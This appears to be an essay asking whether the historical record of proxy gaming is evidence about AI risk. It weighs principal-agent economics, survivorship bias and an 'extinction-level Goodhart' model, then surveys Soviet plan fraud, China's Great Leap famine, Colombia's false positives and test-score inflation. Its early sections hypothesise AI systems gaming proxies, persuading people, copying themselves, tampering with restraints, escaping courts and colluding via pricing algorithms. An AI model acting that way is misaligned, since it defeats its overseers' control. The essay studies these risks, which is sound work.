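Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, the researchers who put Hanson's objection to Christiano, make the most detailed case for this view in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They compared economists' models of delegation with Christiano's scenario and with the older one that Yudkowsky feared, in which a sudden leap in ability leaves a single system pursuing a badly specified goal. They concluded that the models provide little evidence for or against either scenario.

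### What the models leave out

In nearly all of these models, the principal knows every action open to the agent. A driver may not be able to tell whether the mechanic replaced her brakes, but she knows he either did or didn't. The older scenario involves an action nobody thought of. Carlier and Davidson take an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates.

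An economist could easily model this. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, said that a principal who rewards an outcome without knowing that a harmful action can also produce it could end up paying an agent to kill everyone. He suggested that economists give such models little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. It follows directly from the assumption about what the principal has overlooked, and the two sides disagree about whether people will overlook something like the catalyst.

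Hanson replied in the comments that real working relationships are full of things the principal didn't think of. If leaving them out made the models bad at explaining real agency problems, economists would have had strong reason to include them. He added that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. So either the surprises from AI would be of a different kind or scale, or someone should build the missing model. One of the pair agreed that the older scenario requires surprises on a very different scale, and that this counts against it. But such surprises would follow fairly naturally if a huge gap in intelligence opened suddenly, so the disagreement again depends on how sudden progress will be, which the economics of delegation can't settle.

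Economists also rarely model an agent that reasons better than its principal. Carlier and Davidson asked several specialists in contract theory and searched extensively, but found only two papers that do. Hanson said that some such models exist and don't show hugely greater rents. Carlier and Davidson don't describe how they searched, so it is hard to judge whether they missed any papers. But if they are right that there are so few, Hanson also has little evidence for his claim.

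Christiano suggested treating a gap in intelligence as a gap in information, since a cleverer agent knows things that the principal could have worked out but didn't. If a client can't tell whether a job costs $10,000 or $14,000, the contractor can charge $14,000 and keep an extra $4,000. If he invents a way to do it for $5,000 that the client has never heard of, he keeps $9,000. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as facts about an agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of it. Their ability to invent secret methods like the contractor's might be one reason. However, the client still pays $14,000 and is no worse off, so the example fits Christiano's later account, in which AI systems grow rich without making people poorer.

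The models are also brittle, in that a small change in the assumptions can change the conclusion. Carlier and Davidson quote a standard textbook's admission that economists have found very few general results about what the best contract looks like. Hanson objected that people could make this complaint about theory in any field. He would be right if Carlier and Davidson were criticizing economics as a whole, but they claim only that a finding of modest rents in one setting doesn't carry over to a setting with different assumptions. For the same reason, nobody can use the existing models to predict enormous rents.

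Finally, rents are too narrow a measure of harm. If an agent saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots the principal, the murder doesn't appear in the rent he earned on the job.

### Contracts that nobody can enforce

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought Hanson's argument depended entirely on institutions or rivals that stop agents from abusing their position. Economists mostly study agents whom a court can punish, but political history has many agents whom nobody could punish. Hanson had imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and Armstrong's first example was Edward V of England, who became king at twelve in 1483. Within months his official protector deposed him and took the throne as Richard III, and he probably had the boy killed. Armstrong also cited Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya (now in Thailand), whose chief administrator removed him after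 36 days.

Hanson replied that a few such cases don't show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. Another commenter proposed a better test, comparing how often advisers depose child rulers with how often they depose adults. If the rates were similar, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser would seem to matter little. Similar rates would answer Armstrong's examples but not his main point, because the modest losses in most models still depend on a working legal system. Hanson agreed that economists usually don't model norms and laws.

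Carlier and Davidson think the assumption will hold in more cases than Armstrong does. They argue that it is reasonable while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if other powerful systems do the enforcing. They add that people who couldn't enforce agreements with AI would soon notice and stop using it. This last argument is weak because people might accept small losses for large benefits, and a system that behaves well until nobody can punish it would show no sign of a problem before then.

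Ordinary commercial law also has gaps. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to deal with people and with one another. But Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people built those institutions for people. A court needs to know whom to hold responsible when an AI agent breaks a contract, and no system yet exists for registering such agents. The law also tends not to hold owners responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor control. Governments can probably fix much of this, as they did when they allowed corporations to sue and be sued. But better registration won't help with the systems Armstrong worries about, which are too powerful for any court to restrain.

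Some of the differences favor AI. Most people would rather not work, which is one of the main reasons agents in economic models need watching. Hadfield and Koh note that developers can in principle design systems with no urge to shirk, although they can't be sure what a trained system is pursuing instead.

Some people who know the newer AI systems also oppose this argument. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents built on language models hide information and may pursue goals of their own, which is the situation economists' principal-agent theory was made for. That may well be right, but a theory can describe a problem correctly without predicting how large the losses will be. Carlier and Davidson also want economists to build new models for AI, which could help estimate the rents that AI agents would earn.

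### What a clean record can show

Suppose, using invented numbers, that historians have studied 200 cases in which an institution attached rewards to a proxy, and that none ended in catastrophe. If the cases were independent and each had the same chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance that none would end in catastrophe is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same figure.) At 95% confidence, the record would therefore rule out a chance above about 1.5% per case, but not a lower one.

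Suppose people deploy 100 AI systems, each with a 1.5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. So even after 200 cases without a catastrophe, one could be likely in the next 100.

That is the highest risk consistent with the record, and the true figure could be far lower. If the risk were 0.1% per case, the chance of a clean record would be 82%, and 100 new cases would carry a total risk of about 10%. Using this method alone, historians would need about 30,000 clean cases to show that the total risk from 100 new cases is below 1%.

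Real cases aren't independent, either. Factories under one planning ministry share rules, managers and bad ideas, so 200 of them might provide only as much evidence as 20 independent cases, which would raise the upper limit to about 14% per case. AI systems may be even more alike. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent will tend to make the same mistakes, and cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. If the 100 new systems were all copies of one, they would be closer to one case than to 100, and the chance of any catastrophe would be nearer 1.5% than 78%. But a catastrophe could then involve all 100 systems at once.

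The calculation also assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones, and clean cases, however many, can't test that assumption. An engineer who has watched 200 cars cross a bridge still doesn't know whether it will hold a train. Hanson and Grace could fairly reply that the engineer knows what is different about a train, and that anyone who dismisses the record should be able to say what is different about AI. Carlier and Davidson would answer that AI could be cleverer than its overseers, think of actions they hadn't considered and, in the worst case, be beyond the reach of any court.

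### Failures that would have left no record

People can list past disasters only if someone survived them. Imagine 1,000 planets, on each of which people set 200 targets that each had a 1.5% chance of killing everyone. On average, about 49 planets would survive. Historians on those planets would find no extinction in their records, just as they would if the risk had always been zero. Judging a risk only from those who lived through it is called *survivorship bias*. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters here. On some accounts, a record without extinction still provides much of the evidence for low risk that it appears to, because a safer planet is more likely to have historians on it.

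For most targets the correction is small, because nobody thinks a sales quota or a school test could have wiped out humanity. For the same reason, the fact that two hundred such targets didn't cause extinction is weak evidence about the risk from a target that could.

Disasters short of extinction leave survivors and usually some documents, so the historical record should be much more reliable about them. If stronger optimization of proxies can cause extinction, we might expect some very large but survivable disasters first. But Christiano worries that there may be no medium-sized failure before the one that causes extinction.

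### Why models may not help

Researchers who can't safely learn from experience might turn to theory. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a useful theoretical model would have to contain. They define an "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which holds that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the law is true.

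Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with an example in which Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model for checking his argument can be crude in many ways, but it has to include the Moon's motion. They then go through a common argument for extinction from AI and work out what a model needs to include to check each step.

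- People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas like happiness and being alive are hard to define in physical terms. A model in which the AI chooses between actions labeled "help" and "harm" leaves out this difficulty.
- A system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take things apart for resources. The model must therefore let it dismantle almost anything.
- Enough of this would kill everyone, so the model needs an outcome that represents human extinction. A crash in a boat-racing game could represent the captain's death, but that isn't enough.
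- Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful system. The model needs at least one way around them, such as people whom the system can persuade, the ability to copy itself, restraints it can tamper with, or possibilities its designers don't know about.

Each requirement makes the model more complicated, but a rigorous proof needs a model simple enough for experts to solve, as they have solved some forms of poker. The real world meets all four requirements, but nobody can solve it. Experiments might require increasingly powerful AI, and so create the danger they were meant to measure. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the risk of extinction could be real even if existing scientific methods cannot detect it.

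They suggest that every adequate model may be too hard to solve, but they don't prove it. They also accept that researchers may be able to study parts of the question separately, such as whether people can restrain a system smarter than they are. Their law describes only what happens at the extreme, not how much optimization it would take to get there or whether anyone could ever build a system capable of it. The historical record meets their four requirements because it concerns the real world, but it doesn't include a sufficiently powerful optimizer.

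### If the mechanisms turn out to be the same

These doubts apply more to forecasts of how much harm AI will do than to explanations of how the harm would happen. If researchers find that AI systems game proxies in the same ways as people, by neglecting whatever the measure leaves out, exploiting loopholes and falsifying results, then anyone who had dismissed the record would have to concede that it shows where to look for gaming and which repairs have worked. For example, the multitask model in economics, in which rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work, could apply whether or not the agent is human. Mild cases would then be relevant as well as disasters. The record still wouldn't settle how bad things could get, since the same mechanism might do more damage under more pressure.

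If the past is too different from AI to reassure us, its famines and frauds shouldn't alarm us about AI either. People who set the record aside can for now rely only on arguments and on experiments with current systems, and that should probably make them less confident that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

Similar results can also have different causes. Members of a price-fixing cartel usually have to communicate, and investigators look for evidence that they did. Hadfield and Koh describe studies in which separate pricing algorithms set prices above the competitive level, both in laboratory simulations and in real markets. Some researchers think this happens because the algorithms stop trying alternatives too early. An investigator who knew only the history of cartels could correctly predict the high prices but look for secret messages that were never sent.

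## Production targets, grain reports and body counts

All three views draw on a historical record that most people know from anecdotes, and the most famous anecdote is probably a joke. In it, a Soviet nail factory had a quota for the number of nails, so it made many tiny, useless ones. When Moscow switched the quota to weight, the factory made a few enormous ones. In the 1950s the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a nail so large that it hangs from a crane. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and his boss replies that it doesn't matter, because the factory has met its plan at one stroke.

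*Newsweek* reported in 1957 that something similar had happened at a real factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. The manager reportedly made only small nails under one quota, only large ones under the other, and never any medium ones. It's unclear whether the reporter had a source or was passing on the joke.

The economic historian Alec Nove collected cases of Soviet enterprises distorting their work to meet plan targets. Mills with targets in tons made sheet steel too heavy and avoided orders for thin sheet. Truck depots with targets in ton-kilometers sent vehicles on pointless journeys. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader from 1953 to 1964, complained in public about heavy chandeliers, made under targets in tons, and oversized sofas, made under targets in rubles. Nove called such examples "semi-anecdotal". They show that the distortion happened but not how common it was.

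### How a plan went wrong

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set priorities, and planners turned them into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Industrial quotas were usually in rubles at fixed prices, and quotas for food and timber were in weight or volume. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of Soviet accounting fraud, reports that a factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%.

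Planners had neither the time nor the information to specify every size of nail, so they set totals. The products that customers needed would add up to the planned total only by coincidence, and a factory director lost his bonus for missing the total but not for disappointing customers. He therefore had reason to make whatever mix reached the total most easily, and to avoid new designs, because changing over a production line interrupted output.

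Planners knew this and kept trying to fix it. They added targets for costs, wages and the range of goods, but each brought its own distortion. Pressure to cut costs, for example, discouraged factories from improving quality. Adding targets also made them more likely to contradict one another. Removing items from the plan didn't help either, since factories tended to stop making whatever it left out.

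Success also created a problem, because planners used this year's output to set next year's quota. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled how a manager weighs a higher reward now against a harder target later, over many periods.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a factory earns a bonus *b* for every ton above its target, and each year the planners move the target halfway to the latest output. One extra ton this year earns *b*, but it raises next year's target by half a ton, the following year's by a quarter of a ton, and so on. If the manager values a bonus next year at 90% of one today, the higher targets cost him 0.45*b* + 0.2025*b* + …, or about 0.82*b* in all. The extra ton is worth only 0.18*b* to him, so he has little reason to make it.

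Managers responded by hiding how much they could produce. They kept unauthorized stocks of materials, machines, workers and even land, both to keep their quotas low and to survive a late delivery or a sudden increase in the plan. Harrison found an Uzbek cotton farm that overstated its yields by using undeclared fields. In the 16 fraud cases he found where the files give the claimed result as a percentage of the plan, the lowest claim was 100% and the median was 100.9%. Although these managers were inventing their figures and there were generous rewards for beating the plan, hardly any of them claimed far more than the plan required.

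Bhaskar (2014) notes that the ratchet also arises in capitalist firms. But a rising target doesn't always discourage people. *The Ratchet Effect*, which analyzes nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, finds strong evidence that good results led to higher targets, yet good performers saw their next targets as less difficult. They may have improved by more than their targets rose. A Soviet planner who demanded everything a factory had shown it could do would have left it much less room to do the same.

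### False reports

A manager who ran out of reserves could add fictional goods to the report on the plan. Russians called these *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Reporting them was a crime, and it was risky because another factory or a state shop was waiting for the goods and would notice if they didn't come. So the manager usually needed the buyer's help.

Earlier scholars relied mostly on censored newspapers and interviews with emigrants, who reported that small lies were everywhere and large ones rare. Harrison used two sets of records from the Soviet archives. The first summarizes 59 of the 160 trials that followed a secret July 1946 decree against false reporting. The second covers 101 investigations between 1943 and 1962 by the party's control commission, which dealt with misconduct by party members. The commission considered 88 of the cases proven.

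Where these files give a figure, the average fraud covered 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. The average loss was about 125,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases, when the average monthly wage was between 570 and 1,000 rubles. But officials probably chose the more striking cases to record, so these averages are a poor guide to the size of the typical fraud.

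Harrison sorts the frauds by how the manager expected to get away with them. In the mildest kind, the manager counted future output toward the current plan. Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk told Moscow that it had met its plan for August 1943, though it didn't finish the August tanks until September 15. The regional party knew that September would fall short too, and told the director to catch up quietly. The fraud probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew the truth, began to grumble.

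Other managers did not intend to catch up. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and in some cases roofs. The leaders had shared a bonus of a million rubles for the previous year's program.

In the largest schemes, the buyer took part too. In November 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine issued receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that farms were supposed to deliver in the spring, and the state paid the farms 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms had to buy back the undelivered potatoes at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. Both sides had met their plans on paper, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and workers in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

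On the severity scale, the tank factory is level 1 because the tanks arrived two weeks late. The apartments are level 1 or 2, depending on how many people would have had a finished home without the rush. Ovruch is probably level 3, because the scheme took money from farms that were already short of potatoes.

Punishment was rare and almost random. During the crackdown of 1946 and 1947, courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants in the first four months and sentenced four people to death. By late spring most republics were reporting one or two trials a month, or none. The campaign was tiny by Soviet standards. In 1948, courts jailed more than 300,000 people under a new law on theft of state property. Outside such crackdowns, about four in five proven party cases ended with a transfer to another job or something milder. Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and the penalty.

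The Soviet state had inspectors, informers and the death penalty, but lacked the will to use them consistently against false reporting. Harrison thinks this was partly because experienced managers were scarce. Local party bosses also needed good figures from the factories below them, so they were often accomplices. And when Moscow had set an impossible plan, a false report could suit everyone better than admitting the mistake.

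Nobody knows how many cases never came to light. Harrison offers an illustrative calculation in which about one minor fraud in a thousand reached the files, but he bases it partly on surveys of misconduct among scientists, which are weak evidence about lies by Soviet managers. His evidence on change over time is stronger. The party cases came in three waves, and the last and largest, around 1960, consisted mostly of schemes like Ovruch's. Harrison suggests that managers copied one another and grew more confident as they went unpunished.

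### Three years' meat in one

The best-documented fraud of that last wave took place in Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow. Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in meat production, which meant roughly tripling output. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs the fraud from party archives.

Ryazan delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. In December the regional party pledged 75,000. A few days later a trusted agent of Khrushchev's arrived and asked for 150,000, supposedly on his behalf. The regional party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed, and the pledge appeared on the front page of *Pravda*. A year later he announced that Ryazan had met the pledge, and the national press celebrated.

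An investigation in late 1960 found that the region had really produced about 60,000 tons. The rest came from three sources:

- Ryazan's agents had bought about 39,500 tons in other regions and even in Moscow shops, which moved meat around the country without adding any.
- Another 31,200 tons consisted of cattle that farms had nominally handed over but kept for fattening. Some of these animals counted twice and others didn't exist.
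- At least 16,800 tons was pure paper, as shops sold meat back to farms, which then delivered it again as new.

Warnings reached Moscow early. In spring 1959 inspectors found fake receipts from state farms, but Larionov and his deputies traveled to Moscow and the inquiry stopped. In October two statisticians went to investigate how 26,000 tons of meat had appeared in ten days, and Larionov had them recalled. The following April a procurement officer named Aleksei Evtiukhin wrote to Khrushchev that the paperwork was perfect and asked where the meat was. His district's party secretary called a public meeting to denounce him as a drunkard, and about 60 local dignitaries signed a letter saying he had lied.

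By then Larionov had promised 200,000 tons for 1960. Ryazan's farms had slaughtered dairy cows and young stock to meet the first pledge and run up debts of almost 350 million rubles. Larionov killed himself on September 22, 1960, the day before his dismissal. Five leading officials lost their party membership, but nobody in Ryazan went on trial. Elsewhere Khrushchev removed more regional leaders than at any other time after Stalin's death, and in May 1961 false accounting became punishable by up to three years in prison. Khrushchev's colleagues held the affair against him when they deposed him in 1964.

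Ryazan is a level 3 failure. The region delivered more real meat in 1959 than in 1958, but only by destroying the herds that would have supplied meat later. Harrison argues that the lies probably limited the damage, because an honest attempt to reach 150,000 tons would have meant slaughtering even more animals.

Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar region whose leader was just as obsessed with meat and, if anything, more of a bully. Kirov delivered about 97,000 tons in 1959, including some 37,000 bought from the population, but its figures included only 3,100 tons of deferred cattle and under 1,000 tons of paper meat. Gorlizki attributes this to Kirov's leader sacking people so often that officials never trusted one another enough to commit serious fraud together, whereas Larionov had protected the same district secretaries in Ryazan for years. Two regions can't prove this, but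 it fits the earlier suggestion that plots often fail because the plotters don't trust one another. It also suggests that a principal who wants honest figures should worry about how well the agents know one another.

### Growth in spite of the waste

The Soviet economy still grew quickly. *Economic Strategies in the “Khrushchev Decade”* (2024) ranks its growth in the 1950s with that of Germany and Japan, ahead of the United States and Britain, and describes rising food consumption and life expectancy. According to official figures, steel output rose from 55 to 91 million tons between 1958 and 1965, and oil output from 113 to 243 million, both at or above the top of the planned range. The grain harvest fell from 135 to 121 million tons, against a target of at least 164 million.

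False reports probably don't explain much of this growth. Nove argued in the 1950s that managers had no reason to lie more in one year than in another, so fraud would exaggerate the level of output but not its rate of growth. Harrison's three waves show that cheating did vary. He too thinks it is unlikely to have biased long-run growth rates, but it may have distorted figures for particular years.

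The larger question is how much richer people would have been under a different system. *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms* estimates a loss of 12.2% of income per person, but links it to the course of management reforms between 1957 and 1965 rather than to gamed targets. Much of Soviet growth came from heavy investment and from villagers moving to industrial jobs, which would have raised output under many systems.

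Grading the whole economy is awkward because level 3 compares a target with having no target, and a planned economy without targets would have produced very little. Heavy industry looks like level 1, since the state wanted steel and oil and got them, along with a good deal of waste. Consumer goods and farming did worse. People who find the record reassuring can fairly point to the steel, but a command economy's successes are mostly in things that are easy to count.

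### Grain that didn't exist

China's Great Leap Forward began with false reports much like Ryazan's. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged farms into huge communes and demanded a sudden jump in grain and steel output. Officials competed to announce record harvests, and those who doubted the numbers risked being denounced. The government claimed a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tons, then cut the figure to 250 million. The official figure is now about 200 million.

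These reports led leaders to believe that China had more grain than it could use, so they reduced the area planted with grain, kept peasants working on dams and backyard furnaces, and continued to export grain. The state also took part of each harvest to feed the cities, and officials considered the inflated figures when setting the amounts. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tons, but the state took about 67 million, or two-fifths, up from less than a third the year before. It sold some of this back to villages. When collectors found less grain than a commune had claimed, many concluded that the peasants were hiding the rest, so they searched homes and beat people to get it.

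Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed, between 1959 and 1961, range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. Many scholars settle on about 30 million. By any of these estimates, this is level 4.

False figures were one of several causes of deaths in China's Great Leap famine. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) measured how much more grain each province took than its harvest could bear, and compared this with the careers of provincial leaders. The most zealous leaders were alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who ranked just below full members and had the most to gain from promotion. In their provinces, excess procurement was about 3% higher and the excess death rate was higher by about 1.1 per thousand people. Kung and Chen calculate that political rank alone explains about 17% of the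 excess death rate. This is good evidence that career rewards caused deaths, but it covers only the difference between two ranks of official, so it misses any pressure that all the provinces shared.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that the countryside still had enough food on average to prevent mass starvation, and that during the famine more people died in the regions that produced more grain per person. They explain this by the way the state set its demands. It estimated a region's harvest largely from earlier years, took a larger share from productive regions, and couldn't adjust when the harvest failed, so regions that had always done well lost far more than they could spare. Meng, Qian and Yared attribute roughly a third to two-fifths of the deaths to this rigidity.

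Their mechanism doesn't require anyone to lie, since honest figures that were a year out of date would have led to the same demands. The estimate therefore doesn't show how many people died because of inflated reports. *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005) attributes about a third of the fall in grain output to moving labor and other resources out of farming, and a little over a quarter to excessive procurement, which left peasants too hungry to work. These shares measure different things and overlap, so they can't be added together. False reports probably made all these causes worse by hiding the need to change course, but nobody has isolated their contribution.

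Officials in both China and Ryazan reported food that didn't exist, and the two cases differ mostly in what the government did with the false number. Ryazan's officials covered the gap with money, meat from other regions and the region's own herds. Chinese collectors went to the villages and took the grain that people needed to live. The gaming in China was no cleverer than in Ryazan, and much cruder than Ovruch's potato receipts.

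At a party meeting in July 1959, the defense minister Peng Dehuai wrote to Mao criticizing the Leap. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against "rightists", after which few officials dared to report a shortage. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province where perhaps a million people died, local leaders kept reporting good harvests and stopped letters from leaving. The central government did not replace them until late 1960, when it also started to reverse its policies across the country. It lowered its grain demands in 1961, imported grain and closed the communal kitchens. Outsiders learned the scale of the deaths only in the 1980s, when China published census data that demographers could use as an audit measure.

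### Corpses as results

After Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002 and promised to defeat the guerrillas, the army judged its units largely by the number of enemies they killed in combat. Soldiers credited with kills could expect leave, medals and promotion, and in 2005 a secret defense ministry directive set cash rewards for killing or capturing members of armed groups.

Some units met the demand by murdering civilians. They lured or abducted poor young men, shot them, dressed the bodies in fatigues, placed weapons beside them and reported them as combat deaths. Colombians call these cases "false positives". The body count was accurate, but many of the dead were not combatants.

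Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, tested whether the rewards were responsible. They reasoned that colonels would respond to the rewards more strongly than generals, because colonels still hoped to be promoted to general, and that soldiers would take more risks where local courts were weak. During the years of strong incentives, false positives rose more in municipalities where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades, and also in those where the judiciary was weaker. Other differences between colonels and generals could also have contributed, but the increase came with the policy, as one would expect if career rewards were driving it.

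Acemoglu and colleagues found no discernible improvement in security from the stronger incentives, and some sign that local courts became worse. A defender of the policy might still argue that it worked, despite the terrible harm it did, because Colombia as a whole became safer in those years, with far fewer kidnappings. The murders put the case at level 4, and it is probably at level 2 or 3 even when judged by the army's own goal.

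Colombia and China both suggest that the severity of the harm doesn't depend mainly on how cleverly people search for ways to raise a number. Dressing a corpse in a uniform takes no special intelligence. In the worst cases, the easiest way to raise the number was to harm people who couldn't defend themselves, and the institution that set the target didn't look closely at good news. This partly supports the fear that institutions treat people worse when they can ignore them without consequence. But Colombia was a democracy with elections, courts and a free press, and the killings still went on for years.

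Families and human rights groups had long been reporting "false positives", civilians whom soldiers killed and counted as combat deaths, when a group of young men disappeared from Soacha, a poor suburb of Bogotá, in 2008. Their bodies were found hundreds of kilometers away near the Venezuelan border, where the army had recorded them as combat deaths. The government dismissed 27 officers and soldiers, including three generals, and the head of the army resigned. The army had already issued an order in 2007 that ranked persuading guerrillas to surrender, and capturing them, above killing them. The number of false positives fell sharply after the scandal.

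Counting the victims took much longer. Prosecutors had listed 2,248 victims killed between 1988 and 2014. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the guerrillas, compared that list with records from other state bodies and victims' groups. In February 2021 it announced that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 people between 2002 and 2008 and presented them as combat deaths. Uribe rejected the figure. In September 2025 the tribunal sentenced its first group of soldiers, twelve men from one battalion on the Caribbean coast, for 135 killings.

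## School tests and hospital waiting times

The effects of targets are easier to judge in schools and hospitals than in Chinese communes that reported their own harvests. Pupils often take both a test with high stakes for their school and one with none, so researchers can compare the scores. Researchers can follow pupils into adult life and check hospitals' reported waiting times against what patients say. Many studies also compare places that had a target with places that didn't.

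### How test scores inflate

*Score inflation* is a rise in test scores that is larger than the rise in what pupils know. It can happen without cheating, because a test covers only a sample of what pupils should have learned. A state math exam for ten-year-olds may have only 50 questions. If its area questions always include a drawing of a rectangle, teachers can drill pupils to multiply the two numbers on the drawing. Scores will rise, but some of those pupils will be stuck when they have to work out how much carpet a room needs on another exam.

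American researchers usually check for score inflation with NAEP, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each participating state. It produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so officials can't use it to reward or punish a teacher, and teachers have little reason to prepare for it. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than one child could get through. Pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count, but if their effort stays the same each time, the trend is still a fair guide.

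Because the two kinds of test have different scales, researchers compare gains in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and a gain of half a standard deviation moves that pupil to the 69th.

Kentucky began rewarding and penalizing schools in the early 1990s based on the results of a new state test called KIRIS. Scores rose in every subject. "We're real happy with the gains over the last five years," an education department spokeswoman said in 1997 (White, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, 1997). *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron of the RAND Corporation, examined how much of the gain was real. Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS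 had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, enough to move an average pupil to the 77th percentile. Kentucky's fourth graders showed no improvement in reading on NAEP, a national test. They did improve in math on NAEP, but their gains on KIRIS were about four times as large.

Reading in Kentucky is level 2 on the severity scale because the goal didn't change. Math is level 1 at best, since NAEP math scores were also rising in the rest of the country. A draft report to Kentucky's lawmakers, which Education Week (1998) obtained, said its writers would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without changes to the system.

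### The Texas miracle

Texas had the most celebrated gains. Pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to finish high school, and officials used the results to judge principals and teachers and in some cases to set their pay. Scores rose so fast, especially among black and Hispanic pupils, that people called it the "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these gains with the state's results on NAEP, a national test.

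Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, which nobody was preparing for, the gains were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for black and Hispanic pupils. These gains were only about a third to two-fifths as large as those on TAAS, and about the same as the gains of pupils across the country. Eighth-grade math followed the same pattern.

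Fourth-grade math was the exception. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain, although their gains on TAAS were larger. Fourth-grade math is therefore level 1 and reading level 2. The math result needs a caveat, because Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from NAEP and holding more pupils back a year, both of which raise the average.

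The worst distortion was in the gap between white and black pupils, which was shrinking quickly on TAAS. By 1998 the gap on NAEP was about twice as wide as on TAAS, and slightly wider than it had been four years earlier. Klein and colleagues couldn't establish why the tests differed, but they suspect that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent the most time on narrow test practice. TAAS was also too easy for some pupils, which would have narrowed the gap by itself, because children who already have nearly full marks can't improve much. A policymaker who relied on TAAS would have thought the gap was closing on its own.

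Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. Schools that did well on one of the three usually did well on the other two, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Their correlations with TAAS ran from −0.07 to 0.21, so a school's TAAS average was almost no help in predicting its results on the other tests. The schools were all in one part of a very large state, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to draw wider conclusions from them.

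In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney reports that the share of pupils who passed all three TAAS exams needed for graduation rose by 20% between 1994 and 1997, while the share who passed all three parts of a state test of college readiness fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. The fall is so steep that a change in who took the college readiness test may explain part of it.

Another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had recently found that Texas pupils scored higher on NAEP than pupils from similar backgrounds elsewhere. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent conflict between the two reports. The later one came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. The findings are partly compatible, because Texas schools could have been better than most for children of a given background even though the state's own test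 exaggerated how fast they were improving.

### Changed answers and pupils near the line

Some teachers raised scores by correcting the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched Chicago's elementary schools for classes where scores jumped one year and dropped back the next, and where many pupils gave the same string of answers to neighboring questions. Either pattern can occur honestly, but the two together are hard to explain without cheating. They estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators happened in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. When the school district retested some classes under close supervision, scores fell sharply in the suspect classes but held up in classes the researchers believed had good teachers.

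According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, teachers in California schools whose test scores rose sharply could earn bonuses of up to $25,000, and in other states a school's whole staff might have to reapply for their jobs after years of bad results.

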